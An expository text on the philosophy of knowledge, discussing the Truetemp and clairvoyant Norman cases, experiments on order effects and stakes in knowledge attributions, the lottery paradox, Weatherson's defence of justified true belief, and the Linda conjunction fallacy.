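Goldman agrees that Norman and Truetemp seem not to know, but he thinks the impression is misleading. On his account, people carry a mental list of familiar ways of forming beliefs, with sight, hearing and logical reasoning marked as good, and guesswork and wishful thinking as bad. They judge a new case by roughly comparing it with the list. They find the belief justified if the process resembles a good one, but not if it resembles a bad one or nothing on the list. Goldman thinks people have sorted the list by reliability, so reliability is what makes a belief justified. But readers judge a story by the list, not by the reliability of the process in the story.

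In the real world, trusting psychic powers tends to produce false beliefs, so readers already class clairvoyance as a bad way of forming beliefs before they read about Norman. They don't immediately reclassify it when BonJour stipulates that Norman's power is reliable. According to Nagel, Goldman calls this tendency "categorial conservatism" and expects that someone who reflected long and carefully on Norman's world would come to judge clairvoyance there differently.

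Truetemp is harder to explain, because nobody has an opinion about tempucomps. Goldman says that the nearest good process is perception, and that Truetemp does not match it because he has no conscious sensation of heat. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, asks why a failure to match should lead readers to deny knowledge, when it might leave them with no reaction. It might even lead them to attribute knowledge, since people tend to over-attribute it to anyone whose belief they can see is true. Goldman also puts his claim more cautiously, as "a certain measure of reluctance" to call such a belief justified. That is more plausible but much weaker than Lehrer's "Surely not."

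If Goldman is right, verdicts should depend on how familiar the process is. Readers who already believe in clairvoyance should be more willing to say that Norman knows, and people who had lived for years among tempucomp wearers should trust them as they trust people with good eyesight. If these people still denied that Norman and Truetemp know, that would count against his explanation. An internalist could also accept that the list exists but deny that people sorted it by reliability. Sight and reasoning are reliable, but they also give the thinker something to be aware of, such as how a thing looks or a premise. Guesswork is unreliable and gives the thinker nothing like this. Familiar cases therefore do little to show which of these features put a process on the good side of the list.

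### Nagel's self-conscious reader

Nagel thinks Goldman concedes too much when he grants that Truetemp's belief is reliably formed. She points out that in Lehrer's description, the device makes Truetemp think of a temperature, and he then accepts the thought. Thinking of 104 degrees is different from believing that it is 104 degrees, so the belief comes from his acceptance as well as from the device. In BonJour's later version of his story, a clairvoyant called Amanda also accepts the beliefs that occur to her.

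Nagel relies here on a distinction between automatic thinking, such as recognising a friend's face, and controlled thinking, such as long division, which works on what a person has consciously in mind. People can do some tasks either way. Someone asked what he had for breakfast usually just answers. If the police are questioning him after a fatal poisoning, he will carefully reconstruct the morning to make sure he is not remembering yesterday's breakfast. Odd thoughts also prompt this kind of checking, so it is natural to picture Truetemp checking his.

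Controlled checking is reliable only if the person has suitable evidence in mind, and Lehrer gives Truetemp none. Someone who approves strange thoughts without evidence is using a bad method, even if the thoughts all happen to be true. A reliabilist cares whether a process tends to produce true beliefs, which a string of successes does not guarantee. If the tempucomp gave readings that were too high, Truetemp would accept them just as readily. On this reading, a reliabilist can agree with Lehrer that Truetemp does not know the temperature.

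An internalist can change the story to remove the luck. Suppose the surgeon designs the tempucomp so that it makes Truetemp accept its readings only while they are accurate and otherwise switches off. Truetemp still has no evidence that they are accurate. Nagel replies that readers can imagine acceptance only as a process that works on conscious material, so the switch is an arbitrary addition. This is the least convincing step in her argument, because reliabilism is about the process that actually produces a belief, and the surgeon can build that process however he likes. If reliabilists may replace it with one that readers find easier to imagine, they can explain away almost any awkward verdict. Nagel acknowledges a related worry, that readers may pick out the relevant process by relying on a prior sense of who knows. It would then be no surprise that their verdicts fit reliabilism.

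Norman's case needs different treatment, because BonJour does not at first describe him as accepting anything. Nagel notices that BonJour never criticises Norman for forming his belief, only for keeping it when he reflects. She argues that nobody is irresponsible for having a hunch, since people cannot prevent hunches by trying harder. But readers have just imagined Norman searching his mind for a reason and finding none, which makes them self-conscious and self-critical. Psychologists have found that people tend to project their own concerns onto others without noticing. Readers therefore judge the unreflective Norman as if he too were scrutinising himself, although they know he isn't.

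One point in favour of this explanation is that people readily say that someone knows Lincoln's birthday without asking whether he has reflected on how he knows it. An internalist can answer that this person, unlike Norman, could give some reason if asked, perhaps that he learned it at school. A better test would be to give one group of readers Norman's story with BonJour's questions about his state of mind, and a second group the story without them. Nagel's explanation predicts that more people in the second group will say that Norman knows. If the two groups answered alike, it would be hard to attribute the verdict to a self-conscious frame of mind.

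### One person with the new sense, or a whole tribe

The 2001 experiments by Weinberg, Nichols and Stich that used the story of Jill's car also used stories based on Truetemp. In one, a freak accident gives a person a perfectly accurate sense of the temperature, which he has no reason to think reliable. In another, the accident happens to a whole tribe. Most participants said that someone relying on this sense only believed, and did not know, what the temperature was. East Asian students were more likely than Western students to deny that the lone individual knew, but also more likely to say that a member of the tribe knew.

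Weinberg, Nichols and Stich linked this to work by the psychologist Richard Nisbett, who contrasts a Western habit of considering objects in isolation with an East Asian habit of relating them to their surroundings. Nagel suggests that the two groups might still share a more basic rule, such as "seek reliability", and disagree only about whether thinking like one's neighbours is a sign of reliability. This is possible, but it would be difficult to separate the basic rule from each culture's interpretation of it.

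The difference itself may not be real, since attempts to confirm the cultural differences of 2001 have mostly failed.

### Reading another story first

The same person might also judge Truetemp differently depending on what she had just read, which psychologists call an order effect. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) reported such an effect in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*. They gave 228 undergraduates four stories on paper, in different orders. In their version of Truetemp, a falling rock knocks out a man called Charles and rewires his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right. He does not know this. A few weeks later, he correctly believes that his room is 71 degrees, and his only reason is the belief his rewired brain gives him.

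Two of the other stories were meant to be easy. Karen, a chemistry professor, reads in a leading journal that mixing two floor disinfectants creates a poisonous gas, and she warns a janitor who is mixing them. Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and he is right about half the time, including this time. The fourth was a fake-barn story. Students rated how strongly they agreed that each character knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

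Students were less willing to say that Charles knows when they had just read about Karen, a chemist relying on a journal article, and more willing when they had just read about Dave, a man relying on a lucky feeling. Charles's average was 2.8 when his case came first, 2.4 after Karen's and 3.2 after Dave's. Swain and colleagues concluded that verdicts this unstable should not count as evidence against reliabilism. They also pointed out that Lehrer discusses clear examples of knowledge, from perception, testimony and mathematics, just before he introduces Truetemp, and suggested that he may have unwittingly made his readers less willing to attribute knowledge.

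Jennifer Wright's *On intuitional stability* (2010) reports two similar experiments with yes-or-no answers. In one, 55% of students who had just read about Dave said that Charles knew the temperature, compared with 40% of those who had just read about Karen and 26% of those who had just read a fake-barn story. The other used a text close to Lehrer's own and a different clear case of knowledge, in which a woman sees an apple on her kitchen counter. In that experiment, 84% of those who had just read about Dave said that Charles knew, compared with 57% of those who had just read about the apple.

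Wright drew a more hopeful conclusion than Swain and colleagues. Verdicts on the clear cases were stable, and participants were more confident about them than about the unclear ones. She therefore suggested that people can tell from their confidence which intuitions are likely to change with the order of the stories.

Confidence is less helpful in showing which intuitions are true. Nagel draws on experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat, who asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they had never encountered with their English translations. Only 18% correctly matched the Hindi words *ranjida* and *khush* with "sad" and "happy". For pairs like this, which most people got wrong, 34% of the less confident answers were correct, compared with 24% of the more confident ones. Koriat's explanation is that people answer by sampling from a large store of considerations. If nearly all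 of the sample favors one answer, they feel confident, and another sample would probably lead them, or other people with a similar store, to the same answer. On this account, confidence predicts whether a person will repeat an answer and whether others will share it, even if the answer is wrong.

Wright's results fit this model. Her method could help a philosopher avoid verdicts that depend on the order of the stories, but a stable verdict could still be an illusion that most people share.

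In 2012 Weinberg and other colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment and also measured participants' need for cognition, which is roughly how much someone enjoys thinking. Among people with low or middling scores, the results resembled those of 2008 but were not statistically significant. Among people with high scores, the order had a significant effect in the opposite direction. That result comes from only 28 people, so it is weak evidence that thoughtful readers' judgments also depend on order, but in a different way. The rest of the experiment does little to confirm the original effect.

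### The larger experiments

Adrian Ziółkowski tried to reproduce the effect three times, once in Polish and twice in English, and reported in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) that he failed each time. People were about equally likely to say that Charles had knowledge whether they read his case first, after a clear case of knowledge, or after a clear case of its absence. Ziółkowski's samples were noticeably larger than the original one, but he acknowledged that the failures were not decisive, and his studies could have missed a small effect.

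He then ran three much larger online experiments with Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Edouard Machery. They set the sample sizes and main predictions beforehand, and excluded anyone who had studied philosophy or who failed a check question about the story. Each participant read either the Truetemp story alone or another story followed by Truetemp.

| Story read before Truetemp | Falling rock, average rating from 1 to 5 (1,626 people) | Falling rock, answered "yes, he knows" (740 people) | Lehrer's implant, answered "yes, he knows" (555 people) |
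|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 39% | 61% |
| Clear case of knowledge | 3.47 | 41% | 65% |
| Clear case of no knowledge (Dave) | 3.53 | 57% | 68% |
| Fake barns | not tested | 52% | not tested |

The experiment with ratings was the closest to that of Swain and colleagues. Reading about Karen first lowered the average rating by 0.14 points, compared with 0.4 in the original. The effect size was 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.22. The difference was barely significant even on a test that looked only for a drop. Reading about Dave first should have raised the rating but lowered it very slightly.

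In the yes-or-no experiment with the falling rock, by contrast, 57% of people who first read about Dave said that Charles knew, 18 percentage points more than among people who read only about Charles. The figures after Dave and after Karen were almost the same as Wright's. But reading first about the fake barns also raised the proportion who said that Charles knew, to 52%, whereas Wright had found her lowest figure after that case. In the experiment with the implant, none of the differences was statistically significant.

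Ziółkowski and his colleagues tentatively regard the rise in knowledge attributions after Dave as a false positive. The experiment with the implant supports this only modestly, because 68% attributed knowledge after Dave and 61% without him. With 185 people in each group, the real difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 17 points. The ratings are better evidence for their view, since each group had 542 people and those who read about Dave first rated Charles no higher than those who read only about Charles. If the effect is real, it seems to require a yes-or-no answer. They argue that an effect confined to one answer format and one version of the story would have little to do with how philosophers work. They are right about the version with the falling rock, which is not Lehrer's, but Lehrer did ask his readers whether Truetemp knows, which is a yes-or-no question.

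The results do remove the suspicion that Lehrer's plain examples of knowledge biased his readers. In all three experiments, reading a clear case of knowledge first made little or no difference to whether participants said that Truetemp knows. The only substantial changes were increases in attributions of knowledge after the Dave and fake-barn cases, and these cannot explain why Lehrer's readers deny that Truetemp knows.

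Order effects on other intuitions are better established. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers two kinds of moral dilemma, one like pushing a person to his death to save others and the other like turning a switch with the same result. Of those who read about pushing first, 73% rated the two alike, compared with 54% of those who read about the switch first. The order even affected whether they later endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, a principle that philosophers often take to imply that pushing is worse. Of those who had read about pushing first, 46% endorsed it, compared with 62% of the others. So professional training does not protect people from order effects, although these experiments concerned morality. The verdict on Truetemp fits better with Knobe's general finding that philosophical intuitions are stable across situations.

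But in the larger experiments, 61% of the people who read a text almost identical to Lehrer's, with no other story before it, said that the man with the implant *does* know the temperature. Lehrer's argument starts from the judgment "Surely not", so anyone defending it also has to explain why most of these readers disagree.

How the researchers told the story and asked the question seems to matter more than the order. People who read only the falling-rock story gave an average rating of 3.61, which leans toward agreeing that Charles knows. But when another group had to choose yes or no, only 39% said "yes". When the story involved an implant instead of a rock, 61% did. These comparisons are between separate experiments, so they are less secure than comparisons within one, but the gaps are large.

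More people attributed knowledge after reading Lehrer's text than after reading the falling-rock text, although only Lehrer's includes the puzzlement and the acceptance that Nagel thinks lead readers to deny knowledge. Goldman can explain the difference by saying that a thermometer is a familiar and trusted source of information about the temperature, while a blow to the head is not. Nagel could reply that the falling-rock text includes the remark that Charles has no other reason for his belief, which may be just the sort of remark that makes readers self-conscious. Lehrer also explicitly calls the process reliable, which may have persuaded some readers by itself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the accident or implant the same and change one of these remarks at a time.

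## The layover and the lottery ticket: verdicts that shift or contradict each other

Unsteady verdicts about characters as strange as Truetemp and Norman are not very surprising, but verdicts about everyday cases can shift too. In an example by the philosopher Stewart Cohen, Mary and John are at the airport in Los Angeles, considering a flight to New York, and want to know whether it stops in Chicago. They overhear someone ask a passenger called Smith the same question. Smith looks at the itinerary his travel agent gave him and says he knows it does. A quick look at a schedule is normally enough to know this, so it is natural to agree with him. But Mary and John have to meet a very important business contact at the Chicago airport. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint, or that the airline could have changed the schedule at the last minute. She and John agree that Smith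 doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline. It is natural to agree with them too, although Smith's evidence is the same as before.

Keith DeRose tells a similar story about himself in two versions. On a Friday, he and his wife are deciding whether to deposit their pay cheques or wait until the next morning. He says he knows that the bank opens on Saturdays, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, a wasted trip would do little harm, and his claim seems true. In the other, they have just written a very large cheque, which will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday, and his wife wonders whether the bank has changed its hours. He then admits that he doesn't know, and DeRose expects almost everyone to find that true too.

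Both stories change two things at once: how much depends on being right, and whether anybody has mentioned a way of being wrong.

### Why the verdict might change

Cohen and DeRose accept both verdicts. They are contextualists, who hold that the standard for truly saying that somebody "knows" something varies with the speaker's context. Similarly, when a committee chair says that everyone is present, he means every member, not every human being. Contextualists think that "know" requires fairly little evidence in casual talk, and more when a lot depends on the answer or somebody raises a possible error. On this view, Smith speaks truly when he says that he knows, and Mary speaks truly when she says that he doesn't, because she uses the word more strictly.

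John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley developed a different answer, interest-relative invariantism. It keeps the meaning of "know" fixed but makes knowledge depend partly on what is at stake for the person who might have it. Nagel illustrates this with a traveller whose life depends on the layover, and who might therefore need more evidence than other people to know about it. In the Los Angeles airport case, the view seems to imply that Smith can know about the stop, because little depends on it for him. Mary is then wrong about Smith, though she would be right to say that she and John don't know.

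On the traditional view, whether somebody knows something depends only on evidence and other factors that bear on the truth of the belief, and "know" means the same to everyone. One of the verdicts on Smith must then be wrong. Williamson has suggested that people who switch to denying knowledge confuse knowing something with knowing that one knows it. Conee (2014), in *Contextualism Contested*, suggests that the casual verdict may be the mistake. Perhaps knowledge always requires very strong evidence, and everyday claims to know are loose talk, an efficient way to assure people that they can take something for granted. In support, he notes that people often back down when asked whether they really know. Cohen replies that a sceptic can get people to back down even about obvious facts they can see, which they do know on Conee's account.

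Cohen also argues that Smith does not know in Mary's sense. If Smith knows from the itinerary, then Mary and John, who have heard what is in it, know too. But it would be very odd for them to say, "We know the plane stops in Chicago, but we still need to check." Since they clearly do need to check, Cohen concludes that they can't truly say that they know. He considers the reply that the sentence is true and sounds odd only because it suggests something false, as calling Mario a good footballer can when he is a great one. A speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding that Mario is great, but Cohen finds no way to cancel the suggestion that people who know can stop checking.

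Black and Murphy (2005), in *Avoiding the Dogmatic Commitments of Contextualism*, reply that Cohen's argument wrongly assumes that someone who knows something has no need to look for more evidence. A mathematician who has proved a theorem knows that it is true but needs another proof to publish in a journal that requires more than one. A student may know from a good book that Einstein's equation is correct and still need better evidence for a physics exam. Mary and John can therefore say that they know the plane stops in Chicago but need to check *for the sake of meeting their contact*. The itinerary leaves some chance of error, which asking the airline would reduce.

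Black and Murphy notice a weakness in these examples. The mathematician and the student could reach their goals even if the theorem or the equation were false, whereas Mary and John will meet their contact only if the plane really stops. Cohen could therefore adopt a narrower principle, that people who know something have no need to *make sure* of it. This is more plausible but still doubtful, because a pilot may know he has lowered the landing gear and still have good reason to look at the indicator.

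Contextualism also has the awkward consequence that Mary isn't disagreeing with Smith, though she thinks she is, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not". Conee finds it hard to understand how speakers could follow the changing standards well enough to get their verdicts right, when nobody noticed the change until recently and many philosophers deny it even after hearing the arguments. He adds that people can apply different standards without changing the meaning of a word. They usually judge whether a banknote is genuine at a glance and occasionally use a machine, but "genuine" means the same both times. Cohen accepts that contextualism attributes an error to speakers but thinks it is forgivable. So whichever explanation is right, ordinary people are mistaken either about Smith or about whether he and Mary contradict each other.

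### Asking people about the bank

All these explanations assume that the verdict shifts. Rose, Machery and colleagues tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* on 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, using DeRose's story translated into 14 languages. Each participant read about Bob, who suggests depositing some money on Saturday instead of Friday. In one version there is no hurry, and in the other an important cheque will fail if the money isn't in the account by Monday. In both, his wife warns that lots of banks close on Saturdays, Bob says he knows theirs will be open, and the story ends by confirming that it will be open.

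Rose and colleagues first asked how important the deposit was, and analysed only the 3,530 people who answered correctly. They then asked whether Bob's statement that he knows is true, and whether Bob knows or only thinks he knows. They worded the last question more strictly in case people were just taking Bob's point of view.

| Question | Said that Bob knows, little at stake | Said that Bob knows, much at stake |
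|---|---|---|
| Is Bob's statement that he knows true? | 85% | 82% |
| Does Bob know, or only think he knows? | 63% | 58% |

With so many participants, these differences are statistically significant, so the title slightly overstates the result. But a change of three to five percentage points is much smaller than the switch from knowledge to ignorance that DeRose expected. The difference was significant only in Spain, Britain and Japan on the plain question, and only in Germany and the United States on the stricter one. Rose and colleagues wonder whether a slight sensitivity among Americans explains why epistemologists, the most influential of whom are American, were so confident of the effect.

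A contextualist could object that Bob claims to know in both versions, while DeRose's character admits that he doesn't know when much is at stake, and DeRose asked his readers to judge that admission. But John Turri found that people tend to believe what a character says about his own state of mind, so readers given DeRose's wording may accept both the claim and the admission without thinking about the stakes. If readers defer to Bob's claim in both versions, though, their deference could also hide a real effect. The stricter question reduces this worry, since many people who accepted Bob's statement went on to say that he only thought he knew.

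Bob's wife mentions a possible error in both versions, so the experiment doesn't test whether mentioning one makes a difference. Nagel's experiment with Wanda's clock gives better evidence that it does, since students were much less willing to attribute knowledge when a story mentioned a possible error. Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley did report an effect of stakes, using a story about Hannah, who is allergic to Mongolian pine nuts and may have some in her dinner. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer attribute that effect to how vividly the story raises the possibility of error. In the airport story, then, Mary's remark about misprints probably does more to change a reader's mind than her business meeting does.

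In *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, Jackson defends the idea that stakes matter and argues that such experiments don't detect the effect because readers are too distant from a made-up man with a made-up cheque to care what happens to him. This may well be true, but it also applies to the stories from which Cohen and DeRose argued, and it doesn't explain why philosophers reading the same stories felt the shift so strongly.

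### Asking how much evidence is enough

Experimenters find a much clearer effect of stakes when they ask how much checking someone must do before he knows something. Ángel Pinillos told people about Peter, who is checking an English paper for typing errors, and asked how many times he has to proofread it before he knows that there are none. The median answer was two when the errors hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal.

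Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, asked both kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries and 14 languages, including previously untested indigenous groups. They found no effect of stakes when the story fixed the evidence and participants judged whether the character knew, but they did find one when participants had to decide how much evidence the character needed. They conclude that people's beliefs about when it is appropriate to attribute knowledge differ from how they actually attribute it.

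People can answer the two questions differently for a simpler reason. A reader of Bob's story judges whether the evidence he already has is good enough. A reader of Peter's story has to choose a point at which he should stop, and a sensible stopping point depends on how bad a mistake would be. If Black and Murphy are right that people can know something and still need to check it, she might think that Peter knows after two readings but should go on to five. But she can give only one number. Buckwalter and Schaffer found evidence for this in Pinillos's wording. The difference remained when they asked how many times Peter has to proofread before he "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes" that there are no errors. Since hoping doesn't require five readings, the participants were apparently responding to the words "has to" and saying how careful Peter ought to be.

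It is uncertain whether this also explains the 2025 results, and testing the same populations with "hopes" in place of "knows" would be a good way to find out. Even if Porter and colleagues' own explanation is correct, it gives DeRose little help. He says the best grounds for contextualism come from how people use "know" in ordinary talk, but the effect appears in people's ideas about how they should use the word, not in how they use it.

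A newer kind of experiment has given the other side some support. Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou studied whether people take back a claim to know something when the stakes go up. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated their experiment and also found that more people retracted when more was at stake. This also happened when the claim was about what somebody else knew. Retraction is closer to what happens in DeRose's car than a single verdict on Bob is. However, a person who learns that a friend is about to risk a fortune on her word may withdraw it to avoid the responsibility, without thinking it was false.

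### The student's lottery ticket

At the airport, people who change their minds at least give up one verdict when they adopt the other. A puzzle about lotteries, which Gilbert Harman discussed in 1968, is worse, because the verdicts conflict and people go on accepting all of them. In Nagel's version, a student with very little money has bought a ticket in this week's lottery. It seems fine for her to say she knows that she won't have enough money to buy a mansion this year. It also seems fine for her to say that she doesn't know her ticket will lose. But the jackpot would pay for a mansion, and she knows that too. The following claims are then inconsistent:

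1. She knows that she will not be able to afford a mansion this year.
2. She knows that if her ticket wins, she will be able to afford one.
3. If someone knows some things and competently deduces another from them, she knows that other thing as well.
4. She does not know that her ticket will lose, even if she deduces it from what she knows.

If claims 1 and 2 are true, the student can deduce from what she knows that her ticket will lose. By claim 3, she then knows that it will lose, which contradicts claim 4. Claim 3 is a version of the closure principle, which holds that a person knows whatever she competently deduces from what she knows. The name comes from mathematics, where a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives a member of the set. The whole numbers are closed under addition, for example, because the sum of two whole numbers is always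 a whole number.

The risk of error doesn't explain why people deny that the student knows her ticket will lose. Suppose her chance of winning is one in ten million, and one airline schedule in a thousand misprints a stop. Her belief that the ticket will lose is then ten thousand times less likely to be false than Smith's belief about Chicago. People still tend to say that Smith knows and the student doesn't.

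Each claim is hard to give up. Claim 2 is arithmetic. If claim 1 is false, we also lack a great deal of other knowledge we think we have, because the same problem arises outside lotteries. A man may say he knows that his car is in the car park, but not that nobody has stolen it since he left it there. If claim 4 is false and the student knows that her ticket will lose, she ought to be happy to sell it for a penny. She would also have equally good grounds for thinking that each of the other tickets will lose, including the one that will win.

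The remaining option is to reject closure, as Fred Dretske did. He held that a visitor to the zoo can know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a mule painted to look like one. But deduction is as safe a way as any to extend knowledge, and it sounds absurd for the student to say that she knows she'll be too poor to buy a mansion but doesn't know whether she is about to win ten million dollars.

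Contextualists can keep closure in every context. On their account, claim 4 is false in ordinary conversation, claim 1 is false once somebody has raised the possibility of winning, and the puzzle arises because people switch standards halfway through. As in the airport case, though, this means that the student changes what she means by "know" without noticing. Hawthorne, who preferred another solution, admitted that "every candidate story about our puzzle has counterintuitive results", including his own.

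Nagel looks for the source of the conflict in how people think. In 2007 she pointed out that if automatic and deliberate assessments of knowledge follow different rules, people's verdicts will depend on which kind of assessment they are making. Her blog post *Gettier cases revisited* gives an example. A man sees a ball go into a basket, looks away and looks back. If nothing has happened, people say he still knows where the ball is. Yet things look to him exactly as they would if somebody had moved it into a box while he wasn't looking. People don't usually think about what could have happened while he looked away, but once they do, it becomes hard to say why he counts as knowing.

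Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, applies the same approach and traces the paradox to the flexibility of our capacities for representing the world and reasoning about it. When the student thinks about mansions, she probably thinks of her bank balance and her rent, not of a jackpot. A lottery ticket makes her think of millions of possible draws, one of which makes her rich. The deduction applies a conclusion she reached while ignoring the jackpot to a question she cannot consider without thinking of it. If this is right, people should be less willing to say that she knows she can't afford a mansion when they have just been talking about her ticket. The explanation leaves open which way of thinking gets the answer right. But it makes it less likely that the concept of knowledge is contradictory, since people may be switching between two ways of picturing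 the future.

### Which intuition should yield

The four claims about the student can't all be true, so no theory of knowledge can fit every intuition. Philosophers have to decide which ones to reject, and on what grounds. Cohen asks anyone who rejects an intuition to explain why it appealed to people. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle much, because contextualists, their opponents and Nagel all offer explanations.

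Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that philosophers should also consider how good a theory they would have to give up to keep an intuition. He notes that they treat counterexamples differently in ethics and epistemology. Utilitarianism can imply that it would be right to punish an innocent person, which most people find wrong, but few philosophers consider the theory refuted. By contrast, nearly everybody considers the justified-true-belief theory refuted because it implies that Gettier's Smith knows about the ten coins. Weatherson thinks epistemologists usually respond to counterexamples in the wrong way. He agrees that Smith *seems* not to know, but thinks this intuition could be false.

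Weatherson proposes judging a theory by four criteria. It should agree with most intuitions about cases, though intuitions count for less if they are weak, concern bizarre cases, or have an appeal the theorist can explain away. It should also have no unacceptable general consequences, explain the concept in terms that matter to other theories, and be simple. The justified-true-belief theory does badly on the first criterion but may do better than its rivals on the others. Weatherson says it is possible, though perhaps not likely, that these advantages make it true.

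An example from Paul Grice shows how an explanation can undermine an intuition. Gilbert Ryle thought that an ordinary action such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Grice explained why it seems so. People rarely call an action voluntary unless something about it is suspect, so the description sounds strange when applied to scratching. It can still be true, and supposing that it is gives us a simpler account of what "voluntary" means.

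An obvious objection is that someone who says that Smith knows has changed the meaning of the word. Weatherson replies that people who once called whales fish were wrong about whales, rather than using "fish" correctly in a sense of their own. Following David Lewis, he holds that a word means whatever property best combines fitting the way people use the word with being natural, which means roughly being simple and important enough to figure in good theories. Living in water turned out to be less important than other things that most so-called fish have in common, so the word never applied to whales. In the same way, "know" might always have applied to Smith. Weatherson takes the failure of so many attempts to repair the justified-true-belief theory as a sign that no natural property is close to the way people actually use "know". If so, the nearest natural property may be justified true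 belief.

Weatherson does not think every odd remark is a mistake about the facts. He borrows an example from Robert Cummins about a child learning the word "fair". A child who says it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys has bad politics, but one who says it is fair that dreams are purple has probably not learned the word. On his view, two people who disagree mean the same thing by a word as long as the same natural property best fits how each of them uses it.

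Others doubt that "know" has a short definition. It could be like "game", which Wittgenstein thought covers many activities that resemble each other without sharing any one feature. Weatherson replies with an observation he credits to William Ramsey. When a definition of "game" fails, it is easy to find a game it leaves out. Definitions of knowledge nearly always fail in the other direction, by letting in beliefs that seem not to be knowledge. This is some evidence that "know" doesn't work like "game".

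Weatherson also argues that our intuitions about knowledge conflict even without lotteries. Most people find it plausible that people with the same evidence know the same things, that we know a good deal about the world around us, that some victims of a massive deception have the same evidence as we do, and that nobody knows anything false. But if I know that there is a table in front of me, then a deceived person with the same evidence knows that there is a table in front of her, even though there isn't one. He thinks that there is a right answer about which claim to drop, and that we find it by asking which three of the claims some reasonably natural relation could satisfy.

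There are good reasons to doubt that this method favours justified true belief. The Gettier intuition is strong, and on Weatherson's own account, rejecting a strong intuition counts more against a theory than rejecting a weak one. When he wrote, many East Asians seemed not to share the intuition, and he set that question aside. The later study at 24 sites found the intuition nearly everywhere, which makes it harder to treat as a quirk, though people everywhere could still be wrong.

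The justified-true-belief theory also has trouble with the student. If the odds justify her in believing that her ticket will lose, and it does lose, she has a justified true belief and therefore knows it. Weatherson accepts that this seems false and thinks it sensible to suspend judgement on whether it is. But the odds would then justify the same belief about every ticket. If, as Gettier assumed, a belief deduced from justified beliefs is justified, she can justifiably believe that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will. To avoid this, a defender must either restrict deduction or hold that very high odds are not enough for justification. Either change makes the theory less simple than it looked.

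The justified true belief account may not be the simpler one anyway. Williamson holds that knowledge cannot be broken down into parts, and that it is the most general mental state a person can be in only towards truths. His account is at least as brief, and it allows that Smith lacks knowledge. Weatherson admits that such an account could make knowledge natural enough for his purposes.

Weatherson ends with an objection that Peter Klein put to him in conversation. There seem to be two ways for a belief to be both justified and true. When a man reads the time from a working clock, his belief is in some sense justified because it is true. Smith's belief is justified and true only by coincidence. The two beliefs have so little in common that "justified true belief" may be a label for two different things, in which case it isn't natural and Weatherson's defence of the theory fails. Weatherson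 finds this compelling at first sight, and thinks it is how philosophers ought to use counterexamples. The objection relies only on the difference between the two beliefs, which exists whatever people call them, so it doesn't require anyone to trust the intuition that Smith lacks knowledge.

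## Linda the bank teller: intuitions about what it is rational to believe

Philosophers still disagree about whether the intuition that Smith lacks knowledge could give way to a simple theory. In the study of probability, by contrast, there is an equally common intuition that nearly all specialists reject. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students at the University of British Columbia a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then had to tick the more probable of two statements:

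- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of the 142 students, 85% ticked the statement about the feminist bank teller. Their answer is an intuition about what it is rational to believe, and it cannot be right. Let T be the statement that Linda is a bank teller and F the statement that she is active in the feminist movement. Every bank teller either is or is not an active feminist, so:

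P(T) = P(T & F) + P(T & not-F)

P(T & not-F) ≥ 0, so P(T) ≥ P(T & F)

If Linda is certain to be a feminist, the two statements are equally probable, but the longer one is never more probable. This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman called violations of it the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge probability by resemblance. When they asked other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That ranking is reasonable, because a detail that fits Linda makes a description more like her, but adding a detail can never make a description more probable.

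The proof doesn't change the resemblance, so the wrong answer can still seem right to someone who has followed the proof, just as the naive comprehension axiom still seems true to Bealer. Training in probability may not change the impression either. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, ranked eight statements about Linda, and 85% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

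### Wording, counting and money

Tversky and Kahneman tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the rule. They also asked people to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one.

| Question | Made the error |
|---|---|
| Linda: which statement is more probable? | 85% |
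| Linda: "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" against the feminist bank teller | 57% |
| Linda: which statement would you bet on to win $10? | 56% |
| Linda: rate each statement (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 36% |
| Heart attacks: what percentage of the men? | 65% |
| Heart attacks: how many of 100 men? | 25% |
| Heart attacks: how many of 100 men, after also estimating how many are over 55? | 11% |

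The improvement is largest in the last three rows. People who think of a hundred men can see that those over 55 who have had heart attacks are among those who have had heart attacks. The statements about Linda describe one person, so they do not bring groups to mind in the same way.

Offering money did not by itself improve people's answers. In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can never turn up unless the shorter sequence does too. Among students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined playing. The economists whose methods inspired the experiment on Peter's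 watch later had more success with rewards.

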